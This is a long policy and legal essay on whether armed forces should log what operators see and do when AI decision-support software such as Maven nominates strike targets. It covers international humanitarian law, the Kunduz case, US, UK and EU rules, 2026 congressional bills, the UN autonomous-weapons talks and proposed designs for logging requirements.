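Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

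When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A patrol under fire can verify less than planners who have had a warehouse on file for years. Article 57 concerns what people do, so a perfect log does not make a careless review compliant, and an analyst who checks three sources has complied even if they keep no notes.

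States must investigate when a violation is suspected. The Geneva Conventions oblige them to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to bring them before a court. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, suppress them where necessary, and report them. Because international humanitarian law permits some expected civilian harm, a civilian death does not by itself prove a violation, and states have no general duty to open a criminal case after every strike.

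Logs would change a commander's legal position. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility for a breach if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing one, and they failed to do everything feasible to stop it. A weekly summary showing that analysts approve nominations in five seconds might be such information when combined with reports of houses hit by mistake. Some commanders may prefer not to receive such a summary, although one who received it and acted on it would have a good defence.

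International humanitarian law contains record-keeping duties, each with a narrow purpose. States must register prisoners of war and the enemy dead. Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 2003, requires its parties to record the explosive weapons they use, as far as practicable, so that clearance teams can find any that failed to explode. For a strike on a warehouse, an entry giving the bombs' type, number and coordinates would be enough. Protocol V shows that states can agree to record their strikes, but they have not agreed to a similar duty to record how someone decided on a strike.

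Guidance on investigations goes somewhat further. The Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights began work on a set of guidelines in 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined in 2017, and they published 16 guidelines in 2019. According to the ICRC, these range from recording information and identifying incidents that need investigation to the structure of investigative bodies. They start with recording because a force needs records of its strikes to identify suspicious ones.

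The guidelines combine law, policy and good practice but are not a treaty, so a recommendation to record operations does not oblige a state to do so. A force could also follow the recommendation by keeping written orders, radio recordings and a strike log, without recording what operators' displays showed.

### What a commander could reasonably have known

Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time of the attack. The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to lay waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948, reasoning that the destruction could have seemed necessary to him at the time.

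Later versions of the rule also require some effort from the commander. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Under this test, the analyst in the warehouse case would struggle to plead ignorance of the neighbours, because the collateral-damage estimate in the file described them and nothing suggests that the analyst lacked the time to open it.

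The reviewers of the Minab school may be in a better position. If the 2019 comments about the site were cut off from the main database, an officer approving the target in 2026 probably had no practical way to find them. But the United States held both the comments and the target file, so the same strike could be an excusable mistake by the officer and a failure of precautions by the state. It is less clear whether the 2018 satellite images were also out of the officer's reach, because a reviewer who doubted the file could presumably have asked for them.

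A court that applies this rule must know what information was available on the day of the attack. Databases change, and a search a year later may turn up a correction that nobody could have read in time. An operator log would let the court separate three kinds of information: what was on the screen, what the reviewer could have opened but did not, and what reached the system only afterwards. A display record covers only the first, so the log must also preserve the versions of documents that nobody opened.

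Criminal liability usually requires more than an unreasonable mistake. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. An analyst who approves a target without looking may therefore contribute to a violation of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I without committing that crime, so investigators have to say whether they are examining the violation or the crime.

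### The 2009 Kunduz strike before the European Court

A German case shows how much can depend on a record of what a commander knew. In September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers, which then got stuck in a river near Kunduz. A German officer, identified in court papers as Colonel K., ordered an air strike on them. The strike killed and injured around a hundred civilians, according to an analysis in Just Security. Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons, complained that Germany had not investigated effectively, as the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires (complaint reproduced in ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*).

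The colonel had relied on an informant, who reported that only insurgents were at the tankers. Infrared images from two American F-15s showed people on the sandbank, but not whether they were fighters or villagers collecting fuel. The pilots suggested a low pass to scatter the crowd, but the colonel declined. Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010 after concluding that the colonel believed no civilians were present.

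Only the colonel could say what he had believed, and he had an obvious interest in the answer. The prosecutor could compare his account with recordings of the radio traffic between his command post and the pilots, and with the aircraft's thermal images. The European Court of Human Rights gave weight to this material because the authorities had secured it immediately and nobody could have tampered with it. The headnote to *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) refers to facts established "in a thorough and reliable manner". The court unanimously found no violation, according to the press release reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021).

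Hanan lost, but the judgment confirmed that Germany had a duty to investigate. Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its soldiers, and Afghan authorities could not legally open a case themselves. ECCHR, the group that brought the complaint, called the ruling significant for military operations abroad in its *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021). The court also saw no substantive conflict between international humanitarian law and Article 2 over the investigation, which makes it harder for a European government to defend a weak inquiry by arguing that humanitarian law demands less.

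The judgment assessed the German investigation as a whole and did not require armed forces to make recordings. The Kunduz recordings happened to exist and were strong evidence, but they were incomplete because radio traffic with the pilots could not establish whether the informant's words had reached the colonel accurately. In a strike that begins with decision-support software, the commander's belief about the target comes from the nomination file instead of an informant. If an army kept its radio traffic and drone video but not what the software displayed, investigators would again be unable to establish what information had reached the commander.

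The Convention binds the members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Germany and Ukraine. It does not bind the United States or Israel, so nobody could bring the Minab strike to the Strasbourg court in the way Hanan did.

### When there is no log

The effect of a missing log depends on the standard of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a gap in the evidence usually helps the accused. For the analyst whose unit does a third of its preparation on paper, the odds of just under 3 to 1 in favour of nominal approval amount to a probability of about 73%. A command investigation that needs only "more likely than not" could make a finding on that basis, but a criminal court could not convict.

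Some officers may oppose logging because it could incriminate them, but a log could also clear an officer who examined the target properly. Suppose a commander read the estimate, asked two good questions and approved the strike, and a missile then killed a family that nobody knew was in the building. Without a log, the commander could offer only a recollection, perhaps supported by colleagues who are also under suspicion. Colonel K., by contrast, had recordings that fitted his story.

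In a human rights court, missing records may count against the state. The European Court of Human Rights can draw inferences against a government that fails to explain events wholly or largely within its own knowledge. A government that admits it had a log but cannot produce it will find such inferences hard to rebut, and deliberately destroying the log may itself be an offence. If the software never recorded anything, the government has less to explain. So as long as no rule requires a log, a force that worries about litigation has some reason not to create one.

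### American rules on autonomous weapons

National military rules could remove that incentive. They contain many record-keeping requirements, but an auditor has to check whether each one covers a system's design and testing or an operator's actions in a particular strike.

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, a looser standard than requiring a person in the loop for every attack. People who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). Breaking Defense reported that the 2023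 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a review flowchart and ethical principles, but no major new limits on development.

One of those ethical principles is that AI should be "traceable". It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operational methods, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This wording does not call for a log of operator actions. A file that satisfied the principle would contain the training data, the test results and the design choices. An auditor could learn from it how often a model mistakes schools for barracks, but not whether an analyst looked at the picture of a particular school before approving the school as a target. "Operational methods" comes closest to covering the use of the system, but it concerns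 how people are supposed to operate the software, and understanding that does not require a record of what a particular operator did.

The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give feedback on the system's status. This requirement affects what appears on the screen, but the directive does not expressly require a record of what an operator saw, opened or refused in a given attack.

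The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds targets and cues an operator to them, so it covers a ranking function built into a weapon. Maven, which is decision-support software, is harder to classify because it produces a list that people then pass to separate aircraft and ships. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon still applies the directive to drones and munitions and leaves out the software that selects their targets. The gap became more important in March 2026, when the Pentagon made Maven a formal program of record.

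CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. This would cover software that directs a drone fleet on its own. It would probably still exclude a system in which a person approves each target the system proposes, because the approval is an intervention. Even a nominal approval would count, so the wider definition would leave out the systems in which human control most needs auditing.

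### The 2026 revisions

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, an article in Just Security described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. No new edition had appeared publicly by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

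The memorandum sets no duty to log operators' actions. Its passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The requirement that AI systems be controllable is more promising. The memorandum defines this as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it, which CSIS reads as support for bringing targeting software under the directive. Pentagon lawyers could base a logging rule on this requirement, because a commander cannot monitor outcomes without data. But they could also satisfy it with monthly totals of strikes and errors, which would not identify operators or record what they saw on their screens. The memorandum also orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex.

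A 2021 Pentagon memo also encourages monitoring but has less force. Its six tenets for responsible AI stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction. The office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

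No published American rule clearly requires a record of the model output that an analyst relied on to approve a target. A Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September does require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. A programmer who uses a model to write part of a targeting application must therefore record which model it was. The instruction also requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

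### Civilian harm and targeting procedures

The Pentagon issued DoD Instruction 3000.17, on civilian harm, in December 2023 to standardise how commands assess and respond to reports of civilian casualties. The records of each inquiry cover the allegation, the evidence that staff considered, and the conclusion. Data from operators' consoles would be useful evidence, but staff can include it only if the software kept it.

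The American defence authorisation act for 2019 comes closer to a duty to record strikes, because it requires a policy with uniform standards for accurately recording them across the commands. This requirement is part of the law that the Pentagon's inspector general and Elbridge Colby had in dispute when they disagreed over whether the department was complying. Even full compliance might produce only a consistent list of dates, places, weapons and targets. That would help an auditor check whether every strike is in the log, but it would include nothing about the review that came before each strike.

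Joint targeting doctrine and each command's standing procedures may require more than published rules do. Armed forces restrict many of these documents, and a restricted document could easily require a targeting cell to save its console data for a year. The lack of a published requirement is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in civilian regulation. But a secret rule is of little use to a victim's family or a parliament, because neither can complain that a unit broke a rule they have never seen.

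### Britain and other allies

Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, whose current public version dates from November 2024. According to the cover note of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), one aim is to assure Parliament and the public that the ministry is adopting AI safely and responsibly. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) states that the publication turns five ethical principles from 2022, including responsibility and understanding, into more detailed directives.

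The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* covers ethics governance, requirements that apply throughout a system's life, quality, safety, security and assurance, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI rules. Project teams would produce most of the paperwork this implies. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that an accompanying handbook expects developers to build in responsible-AI considerations and document them clearly. Based on the published principles alone, a British team could reasonably decide either that the principle of responsibility calls for an operator log or that a named senior officer and a thorough risk assessment are enough.

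Britain has a further reason to keep logs because it is bound by the Convention, and its investigators may have to meet the standard applied to the Kunduz strike. If British staff approved a strike using software that kept no record, a prosecutor would have fewer ways to test what they believed than the German prosecutor had.

NATO's 2021 principles for AI in defence use language close to the American principle of traceability. So does a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed. The auditable items in the declaration are again methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Neither the NATO principles nor the declaration is legally binding.

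Ukrainian guidance from the legal group ULAG (2026) includes a table for reporting IHL violations and a sample chain-of-custody form. These tools preserve evidence of an incident that somebody has already noticed, so they would not normally include an unremarkable approval.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, although the rule does not apply to armed forces acting in their military capacity. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor a system after its sale, and monitor how it operates. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not specify the exact fields to record.

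It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a crowd. This resembles targeting, because software proposes a match and people confirm it. The Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Measured against the four questions about an approval, the minimum log for these systems looks like this:

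| Audit question | What the AI Act requires the log to contain |
|---|---|
| What was on the person's screen? | The input that produced a match and the reference database searched, but not the display |
| For how long? | The start and end of each use of the system, but not each person's time on task |
| What did the person change or refuse? | No specific entry |
| Who approved what? | The people who verified the result |

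An investigator could use such a log to identify both reviewers of a mistaken match and see the image that led to it, but could not tell whether the second reviewer had examined the image or simply agreed with the first.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company carries out the activity, so a contractor running targeting software for an army is also exempt.

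Even civilian suppliers do not have to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for biometric identification or credit scoring, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI covered by EU product-safety law has until August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes, and Article 12 is in Section 2.

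The word "exclusively" means the Act can indirectly affect military systems. If a company sells the same image-search product to police forces and an army, the product also has a civilian purpose. From December 2027, the company will have to build in logging if that civilian use is high-risk. The army could then buy a product that already has logging built in, but the Act would not require the army to turn it on or keep the logs.

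## Proposals to make logging a condition of use

Without a rule requiring records, an armed force can truthfully say it does not know how its own strike came about. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) recounts that after reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI. The Pentagon was more specific in June 2026, when its chief digital and AI officer declared under oath, for a lawsuit against xAI, that the company's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war. Those workflows sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The department can therefore link a tool to a set of strikes, but a total does not show what any reviewer saw.

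Several proposals would make logs of operator actions compulsory. They differ most in what happens when a log is missing. Officials may have to reject the system, the console may block the weapon's release, an investigator may have to examine the strike, the force may have to stop using the tool, or a court may infer that nobody reviewed the target. Some of these consequences have named proponents, and others are possible designs.

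### Refusing to field a system that keeps no log

In June 2026, three senators introduced bills that include record-keeping among their requirements for military AI: Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

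| Bill | Systems covered | Records required | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | AI that supports lethal targeting, including target recommendation, and autonomous weapons | "Logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" | "as appropriate to the application" |
| Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or engage targets | "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" | Most semi-autonomous weapons skip the check before fielding |
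| Kelly | Autonomous weapons and any other AI capability the department develops, buys or operates | Almost the same list as Schiff's | "to the maximum extent practicable" |

Gillibrand's bill attaches the clearest consequence to a missing log. Nobody could approve a high-consequence application for deployment until an official at the level of under secretary or above, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had determined in writing that it met the bill's requirements, which include logging good enough to support "oversight, investigation, and after-action review". Software that recommends targets counts as high-consequence, so the rule would cover systems like Maven even though they don't fire weapons themselves.

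The rule would probably work well on suppliers, because a company that wants the contract will build a recorder, and adding one before deployment costs less than adding one later. The rule has less force once the system is in use. If an administrator stopped recording file openings to speed up a slow console, the monitoring that the bill requires after deployment might catch the change, but strikes in the meantime would go ahead without a usable log and without any penalty. The bill also doesn't specify whether a system already in service needs a new approval.

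The approving official would decide how much logging is enough, and could accept a log containing only names, times and the word "approved". The department would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would have to cover testing, safeguards and the people accountable, but it would not have to describe the log, so Congress might never find out how little the log recorded.

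Schiff's bill is more specific about what the records must contain. They must be detailed enough "to enable post-engagement review of compliance" and name the designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system, so in the Iran campaign the same admiral could have been named in thousands of entries. The requirement to record operators' actions is more useful, because the records could show which analyst took each action.

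Before fielding, three senior officials would have to verify that the interface provides "secure logging to enable traceability". Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode would be exempt from this check, so systems in which a person selects each target would have to keep the records even though no one had confirmed that they can. Schiff's bill may not cover decision-support software. It lists cueing and ranking targets as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a program that sends a list to separate aircraft is not a weapon system.

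Kelly's bill avoids that argument because it covers any "artificial intelligence capability". Its weakness is the purpose it sets for the records, which is to let a reviewer check whether the system enables "ultimate human responsibility", defined in the bill as the ability to exercise "informed human agency". A reviewer can't judge whether an operator was able to make an informed decision without knowing what information the console offered, so there is a good argument that the clause requires a display record. But because the definition concerns an ability, the department could satisfy it by showing that the operator could have opened the collateral-damage estimate with one click, without recording whether anyone did.

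Schiff and Kelly would also require a record of "decision logic", which may be impossible for some models. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the Lantos Commission that complex AI systems can make it difficult to reconstruct how a recommendation was produced, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Storing the input, the output and the model version is feasible, so a bill requiring those three things would be easier to enforce than one requiring decision logic.

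Two observers quoted in Responsible Statecraft disagree about how much qualified language weakens a separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, which would ban certain uses of AI but let the defence secretary waive one of the bans. González called the undefined phrase "appropriate levels" a loophole that would probably make the legislation meaningless. Klare thought the exceptions were strict, but conceded that the department would find a way around Congress if determined to. González's objection applies equally to logging "as appropriate to the application". A short list of mandatory fields would leave less room for interpretation.

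### Logging in the annual defence bill

Most bills never become law on their own, so their sponsors try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Kelly added his provision to the Senate version, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). According to Just Security's July description of that version, Section 1647 adopts the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", sorts systems into two tiers of risk, and creates a repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The description doesn't mention Kelly's duty to record operators' actions. If the drafters left it out, the Senate version would keep his principle of human responsibility but not the records needed to check whether it was followed.

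An incident repository is a poor substitute for logging because people can only report incidents they notice. Kelly's version, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would collect near misses and failures in human-machine interaction, which would help engineers fix consoles. But an analyst who approves a bad target nomination in five seconds and never learns that it was bad would not know to report it.

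Section 1524 of the House version, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would instead make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. This would bring in Maven, which the current directive doesn't cover. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension to mission planning a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The update would have to include requirements on "auditability, traceability, and accountability", but the Pentagon would write them. The Pentagon could require an operator log or repeat the existing principle of traceability, which design documents can satisfy.

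Negotiators from the two chambers usually agree on a compromise for a vote in December or January. A text that combined the House's scope with Kelly's clause on records would be most useful to an investigator. The compromise could also be weaker than either proposal, for instance if it applied the repository only to autonomous weapons.

In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a House bill with a requirement that is in none of the Senate bills. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that, for the law's first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI. Missile defence would be exempt. In the Minab case, a phone call to someone who knew the town might have been enough. To prove compliance, a commander would need to record which source staff consulted, when,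 and what they learned. The log would also have to include the date of the underlying observation, because two sources can share the same error if both rely on the same old database.

Congress can press for records without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) addresses what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. A question with a numerical answer is harder to deflect than one about principles. A committee could ask the department how many of the strikes in Iran it can document with both the software's recommendation and a record of what the approving officer opened. It would also be informative if the department couldn't determine the number.

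### Suspending the tool

Brian Hudson, a political analyst and journalist, proposes a "civilian stop rule" in Foreign Policy In Focus. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger "a temporary suspension" of the software for similar missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approvals, and the public would learn what part the software had played. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some companies stop releasing new versions once a service exceeds an agreed number of failures.

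Hudson's trigger is harm, so a unit could go without logs for years as long as nobody reported a disaster. A missing log could also be a trigger, but the rule would need a threshold. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If innocent faults left one strike in a thousand without a log, there would be 13 or 14 gaps, or about one every three days over a 40-day campaign. Suspending Maven for a week after each gap would keep it off for almost the whole campaign. Following Hudson's analogy, a force could instead set a limit on missing logs, such as 1% of a headquarters' approvals in a month, and suspend the tool only at a headquarters that exceeds it.

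Suspending a system would also send staff back to whatever they used before. That would slow them down, which may be what the rule's supporters want. But it could also move the work to programs and chat channels that log even less, so the rule would have to cover whatever staff use instead.

In its briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), prepared for UN discussions in Geneva that June, Human Rights Watch calls jointly with the campaign Stop Killer Robots for "an immediate moratorium on using any AI system" as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had taken several steps, including requiring traceability in all systems. Every system without adequate records would therefore be suspended from the start, whether or not it had caused harm. The briefing covers decision support and expressly excludes autonomous weapons, for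 which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

A moratorium avoids the problem of detecting missing logs, but it requires governments to give up tools they consider an advantage. The Pentagon made Maven a formal program while it was still investigating Minab, so it is unlikely to agree. The organisation's second demand, for "immediate transparency on the role of AI", is more achievable. A government could publish, for each strike that killed civilians, whether software had nominated the target. Researchers could then make the comparison that was impossible for Somalia. But a government could comply only if it had logged the software's part in each strike.

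### Investigating the strike or drawing an inference

According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills deals with post-strike reviews or investigations when AI has contributed to civilian harm. One possible rule would require an investigation whenever a strike had no complete log, even if nobody had reported harm. It would extend Waldman and Paradis's idea of automatic audits that grow more thorough as a unit skips more steps, by treating a missing log as a skipped step.

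The main benefit would be that the investigator could start within days instead of waiting for a complaint that might take months to arrive. The workload is manageable only if gaps are rare. On a day with 1,000 strikes, a gap rate of 0.1% would lead to one inquiry, and a rate of 5% would lead to 50. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had one person when the Iran war began.

A court could also treat a missing log as evidence that nobody reviewed the target. A fixed rule of this kind for military strikes is again a possible design, although human rights courts already draw inferences against governments that withhold information only they could have. The inference should be weaker the more often recorders fail by accident. Suppose 5% of approvals had no review, recorders fail at random for 1% of approvals, and staff who skipped a review delete a fifth of the logs that would expose them. A missing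 log then raises the probability that nobody reviewed the target from 5% to about 52%. If recorders fail for 10% of approvals, a missing log raises it only to about 13%.

Courts should therefore draw the inference from a gap in the log against the state, not the analyst. The state chooses and maintains the recorder and can show its fault history, while the analyst controls none of this. A criminal court also could not convict an analyst on such a presumption without reversing the burden of proof. Even against a government, courts may require more than a gap. Under the American federal rules of civil procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. A logging rule would have to change that standard expressly, and it would still help only victims who could get a case before a court.

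### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose fifth protocol requires records of explosive weapons. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Under the draft, states should also provide understandable interfaces and training, and reduce automation bias as much as possible. The draft does not require states to log what operators see or do, so even a state with an excellent investigation office could have only video and testimony to examine.

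The draft report that the group circulated in July 2026 went further. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the draft required "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" in the operation and functioning of these weapons. The reference to operation helps because it points to how the weapons are used, not only how they are designed. But traceability could still mean recording what the weapon does without recording what its supervisor does. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, a day before the group's session ended, and a later final report. The final wording may therefore differ from the paragraph that the ICRC praised.

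The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Delegates who want a logging duty have two years to get one into the text, but the duty may end up as a recommendation.

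Even a binding instrument might not cover decision-support software. The December text describes a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". When Maven nominates a building and a commander approves it, a person has intervened. The text also refers to "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology, but targeting software usually passes its results to aircraft and ships that work without it. The text would cover a drone that searches for tanks inside an area its operator has chosen, because setting the parameters in advance does not count as intervention.

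A state could exploit this boundary by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon and telling its operators to press it every time. Other states could object that pressing a button by reflex is not an intervention, but the GGE on LAWS draft does not define "intervention". They would need a log of how operators behave to show which side of the boundary the weapon falls on. The draft allows later changes to its description, so the experts could still define the term, or they could write a separate rule for software that recommends targets. The Geneva exchanges that Human Rights Watch addressed may be a better place for such a rule because they concern military AI in general, though they are informal.

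### The case against a logging condition

A log does not make a strike lawful, but a commander's responsibility for an unlawful strike has practical effect only when someone can establish what the commander knew. Officials who oppose new rules can argue that existing law is sufficient because the commander is responsible whatever software the staff used, so a logging rule would add paperwork without adding a duty to protect anyone. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth began his assurance to senators about human decisions with the words "We follow the law", but investigators have no means of testing the claim that humans make the decisions.

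A better objection is that money for recorders could come from the budget for people who prevent harm, such as the specialists who might have recognised the Minab school. Kelly's bill partly answers this because it would also create a civilian-harm office to coordinate investigations, although Just Security notes that the bill does not connect the office to its provisions on AI. A logging condition should come with staff who have time to read the logs, because unread logs protect no one. If a government can pay for only the recorders or the staff, the case for choosing the recorders is weak.

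Secrecy is a reason to limit access to logs, but not to avoid making them. None of the three Senate record-keeping clauses would require the logs to be published. Storing all the logs centrally gives a spy one valuable target instead of many small ones, so a force may do better to keep full logs at each headquarters and send only hashes elsewhere.

The most serious objection for soldiers is probably that a broken recorder could disarm a unit under attack. This objection applies mainly to rules that block a weapon's release. The Senate clauses would not block release, because they apply before the system reaches the unit.

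### When the recorder fails before a strike

A targeting system could block weapon release when it cannot log the operator's actions. Gubrud and Altmann propose a similar condition, under which remotely operated weapons would not work without two identity keys. Automated lane-keeping in cars will not start without a working recorder. The alternative is to allow release and require a report afterwards. Which is better depends mostly on how long the unit can wait.

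| Situation | Recorder fault blocks release | Release goes ahead, with a later report |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a warehouse | Short delay while staff restart the recorder or move to another console | A gap in the record that staff had time to avoid |
| Vehicle that may drive away | The target may escape | Staff reconstruct the decision from memory |
| Patrol under fire | Soldiers may die waiting for support | The report can wait until the danger has passed |
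| Missile approaching a ship | The crew has no time for repairs | The ship defends itself, and its radar data survive if the combat system was recording |

Blocking planned strikes while the recorder is down would cause little delay. Suppose a console's recorder fails once every 250 hours and takes 15 minutes to restart. It would be down about a thousandth of the time, so a force with 1,000 planned strikes would have to delay about one of them, by at most 15 minutes. With a second, independent recorder, the chance of both being down at once would be about one in a million.

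Those figures hold only if faults occur at random. In combat, a blast or a power cut can disable both recorders just when the unit most needs to fire. An enemy who knew about the block could also attack the logging software to stop the strikes. These risks are a strong reason to place the block in the targeting application, where staff approve planned strikes, and to keep it out of the weapon itself. A fault should never prevent an abort, so the operator must still be able to divert a missile in flight if the recorder fails.

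A self-defence exception is necessary, but a broad one would leave little for the rule to cover. If labelling a sortie self-defence were enough to lift the block, the rule would have covered only about a fifth of American sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018, based on an estimate that Waldman and Paradis cited.

The Senate bills contain narrower exemptions that a logging rule could copy, although they were written for other purposes. Gillibrand's bill defines local defence as the protection of a specific area or a valuable asset for a specific period. Its exception for supervised autonomous weapons covers the interception of urgent or massed attacks, and the targets must be military objects such as missiles and vehicles, not people. Schiff's bill has a similar exemption, which lapses if the defended zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. A ship's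 automatic gun would fit these definitions, so under a logging rule with such an exemption it could fire whether or not its recorder worked.

These rules would not suit a patrol calling for an air strike on gunmen, so that case needs its own exception. The operator could override the block on unlogged strikes by stating aloud who is in danger and from what. If the logging fault has also disabled the microphone, a second person could write down the words and the time. The override would apply to one strike, and staff would have to send a report to someone outside the unit within 24 hours. Each override would also trigger an investigation automatically, because a strike without a log or the usual preparation leaves very little other evidence.

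The hardest case is a vehicle that may drive away. Letting it go could lead to deaths later, but a large share of the targets that turn up unexpectedly might escape, so an override for such cases could be used often. A force could require a more senior commander to approve each override by radio on a recorded channel. Some targets would escape while staff looked for that commander, and a government that adopts the rule should admit this.

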